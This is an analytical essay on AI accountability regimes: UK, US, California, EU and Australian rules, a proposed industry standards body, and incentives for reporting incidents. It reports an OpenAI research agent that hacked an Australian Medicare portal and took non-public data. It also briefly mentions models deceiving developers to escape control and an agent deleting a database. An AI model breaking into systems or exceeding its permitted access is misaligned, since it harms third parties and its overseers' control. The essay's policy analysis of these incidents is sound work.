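Developers told British MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but under the voluntary arrangement each company applies its own thresholds and judges whether its own systems meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to a model, verify a safety claim independently or stop a dangerous project. The MPs want a new regulator with all of these powers, separate from the AI Security Institute, whose testing depends on developers' cooperation.

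President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump described it as "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The companies made the promise publicly at the White House, so breaking it could embarrass them. The accord adds offices and procedures of the kind Meyer and Rowan described, and whether they have any effect will depend on the people who staff them.

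SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that violates its own framework also breaks the law. But the company still decides most of what it commits to, and it can revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. If a framework commits a developer to answering alerts within an hour, the state can punish the developer for answering late, but would have trouble arguing that an hour is too long.

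SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. But California's definition of an incident is narrow, covering mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. A model that broke into somebody else's website and hurt nobody would probably not count.

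The EU's arrangement has the most complete forum. Signing the code of practice is voluntary (Meta refused), but the duties in the AI Act apply even to developers that don't sign. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking those duties, giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. It can therefore fine a company for refusing to answer even if the company's model is harmless. For a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. But much of what developers tell the Commission is confidential, so the public has to trust the Commission to ask good questions.

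England's Building Safety Act 2022, which Parliament passed after the Grenfell fire, tries to make clear who is accountable for safety. SB 53 and the EU's rules do little about this. Under the Act, every occupied residential block of at least 18 metres or seven storeys must have an "accountable person", usually the owner or whoever has to repair the shared parts. If there are several, one is the principal accountable person, who must prepare a safety case report and give it to the regulator on request. Breaching the Act's duties in a way that puts people at serious risk can bring an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison.

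The named accountable person can be a company, which can't be imprisoned. Prosecutors can charge a director who agreed to the offence or allowed it through neglect, but the government dropped an earlier plan to require a building safety manager for every block. The regulator began calling in buildings for assessment in April 2024 and expected to take about five years to assess roughly 12,500 of them, so some accountable persons may wait until 2029 before anyone outside challenges their safety case.

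OpenAI's guidelines for training would also make particular leaders answer for a safety case. That is worth doing, given what Kalev and colleagues found, but they would be answering to their own employer.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show what happened next (all dates are Australian):

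| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, hacks a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves some non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for security tips from the public |
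| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in the government. It told the agency that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed patient records or personal information.

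The 29 days matter more than the 54 here, because sending an email is much easier than finding one break-in among billions of runs. OpenAI sent the email on 9 September, San Francisco time. On the same day, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out the company's view that the law should make developers give "prompt written notice" to organisations whose security their models get around. Lehane was OpenAI's head of global affairs, and his description closely fits the Medicare breach. Perhaps the same change of mind inside OpenAI produced both the email and the proposal. But for four weeks the company hadn't met the standard it was about to recommend, and no rule required it to.

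A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anybody, but had learned to give notice even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

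KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation for why the company wrote to a generic inbox instead of a minister. He said "people" had thought of the breach as a technical situation and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He added that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions. This is a believable account of how sensible engineers might behave, but it attributes the decision to unnamed "people", which is another example of the problem of many hands.

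Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that telling the victims was currently up to them, and that both would welcome a law requiring it. This was probably the most important thing the hearing established. Australia had no rule on reporting AI incidents, so OpenAI could have kept quiet about the portal without violating one.

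So the committee supplied a forum, questions and a judgement (its chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable"), all after the breach. The consequences have been informal. OpenAI had several weeks of bad headlines and changed its practice. Kwon told the committee that new monitoring had let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Formal consequences look unlikely. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's copy of an Australian report, says that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

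The government also handled it imperfectly. The email sat unread for about 36 hours, and another eight days passed before the prime minister's office knew. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He had a good reason, since announcing a flaw before fixing everything can attract other attackers. But a government that has just been hacked may want silence as much as the company does. The public learned about these messages only because a senator asked for them and the minister tabled them on 23 November.

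Parliament moved fairly quickly on new rules. The committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, and Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended putting independent experts inside the leading companies to report incidents and safety findings. On 10 November the government promised mandatory incident reports, independent evaluation of models and a regulator able to impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government published no draft law and has yet to say which companies the rules will cover or how fast they must report. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so OpenAI could still legally keep another such breach secret.

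### An industry body as the forum

In the United States, leading AI companies are planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

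The most detailed account of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. SAFA would open at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The organisers hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself.

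Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body in July. He argued that it would need a lot of money, mostly from industry, to hire world-class researchers and pay for the computing power that large tests require, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. This argument is strong because a committee of MPs can ask why OpenAI waited four weeks to send an email, but would struggle to judge whether a monitor's tests were any good. An industry body could also rewrite its standards faster than a legislature can. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) predicts that standards written today will be inadequate within a year and calls for a permanent body to keep revising them.

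Manheim and colleagues want that body to be independent, though. They argue that standards from the industry itself lack credibility and get in the way of better ones. In nuclear power, aviation, accounting and medicines, they say, an independent body keeps the standards from being merely whatever the industry already does. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's centre for testing AI, complains in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies aren't asking for more oversight from that centre and instead want to set their own auditing terms and choose their evaluators. (Stosz now works at Transluce, an evaluator that OpenAI has hired, so he has seen the arrangement from both sides.)

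Rivals fear the opposite, that the body would be too hard on everyone else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, accuses the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Current plans would exclude Meta and many developers of open models from the first round of assessments, which spares them the cost but may also deny them a say in the standards.

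The comparison with FINRA is less reassuring than it sounds. Stockbrokers pay for FINRA, but the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join it, and it can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. By contrast, a SAFA member that disliked a finding could presumably resign and carry on training models.

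The chemical industry has tried something closer to SAFA. After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, with codes of conduct for its members and, in its first decade, no real penalties for ignoring them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Membership itself may not have caused the slower improvement, since companies with poor records may have joined to improve their reputations. Either way, outsiders could infer little about a company's behaviour from its membership.

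SAFA would be a better forum if it could demand documents without a member's consent and publish its findings without a veto. Its members could also commit several years' funding in advance, so that none of them could punish a critical report by cutting the budget. Lehane says that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. A law requiring the largest developers to belong to SAFA would prevent them from resigning. SAFA would also need to choose its staff carefully. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, would be a well-qualified scientific adviser, but SAFA might then accredit the organisation she founded.

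### Penalties and candour

OpenAI told Australia about a breach that Australia might never have found. A large fine would have given the next company a good reason to say nothing.

Fining developers for break-ins they report could encourage them to hide break-ins, as some invented figures show. Suppose a regulator can fine a developer $10 million when its agent breaks into somebody's system, and has a 10% chance of finding out without a report. Reporting the break-in costs the developer $10 million, whereas hiding it costs $1 million on average. Now suppose the regulator cannot use a report to impose the fine, but adds a $50 million penalty for hiding a break-in. Hiding now costs $6 million on average (10% of $60 million). Reporting costs $1 million on average, if there is still a 10% chance that the regulator proves the case independently.

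A developer that would have hidden the break-in still expects to lose $1 million from it, so the protection doesn't weaken its incentive to prevent one. An honest developer, which would have reported the break-in and paid $10 million, now has less to lose from careless testing. The regulator could restore some of the incentive to test carefully by making every developer pay for the damage, whether or not it reports the break-in.

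Aviation has used this combination for decades. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. In 2001 Denmark made reports compulsory as well as confidential. Air traffic controllers who reported an incident promptly were safe from punishment unless they had been grossly negligent, and those who failed to report one could be prosecuted. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), reports at Denmark's air traffic service rose from 15 a year to more than 900.

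More reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, and Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection for those who report together, so we can't tell which mattered more. An air traffic controller fears losing a licence, while a developer about to sell shares to the public may fear bad publicity more than a fine. For such a company, confidentiality might be the more valuable protection. One compromise is to require notice to the victim and the regulator within days, and publication after a fixed period long enough to repair the flaw.

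The Australian committee favours something like the aviation model. Its final report, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), recommends clear deadlines for reporting incidents. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to give certain authorities, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. The government has agreed to explore such protections but has not promised them.

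A lot depends on what "independently" means. If nobody would have known about a breach without the company's report, any investigation starts from that report. The protection is weak if investigators may follow the leads in it, but if they may not, a careless developer could protect itself by reporting everything before anyone else noticed. Parliament could deal with that kind of abuse by withdrawing protection from a company that repeatedly reports the same sort of breach without fixing the cause.

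Safety cases raise a milder form of the same problem, because outside reviewers can criticise only the developers that publish them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls outside scrutiny essential for safety cases to work as "accountability instruments", and says every frontier developer should publish them. If the law required this, a company would no longer attract criticism just for being open. It might still publish a safety case too vague to criticise, so a regulator should be harder on a developer that leaves out its definition of severe harm than on one that admits its tests were inconclusive.

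Protecting companies doesn't automatically protect the people who work for them. Former employees told the British MPs that commercial pressure, contracts and money could discourage staff from raising concerns. Under a law that shielded only companies, the coding-agent firm could report the deleted database, escape a fine and then sack the night-shift worker who had warned that an hour was too long.
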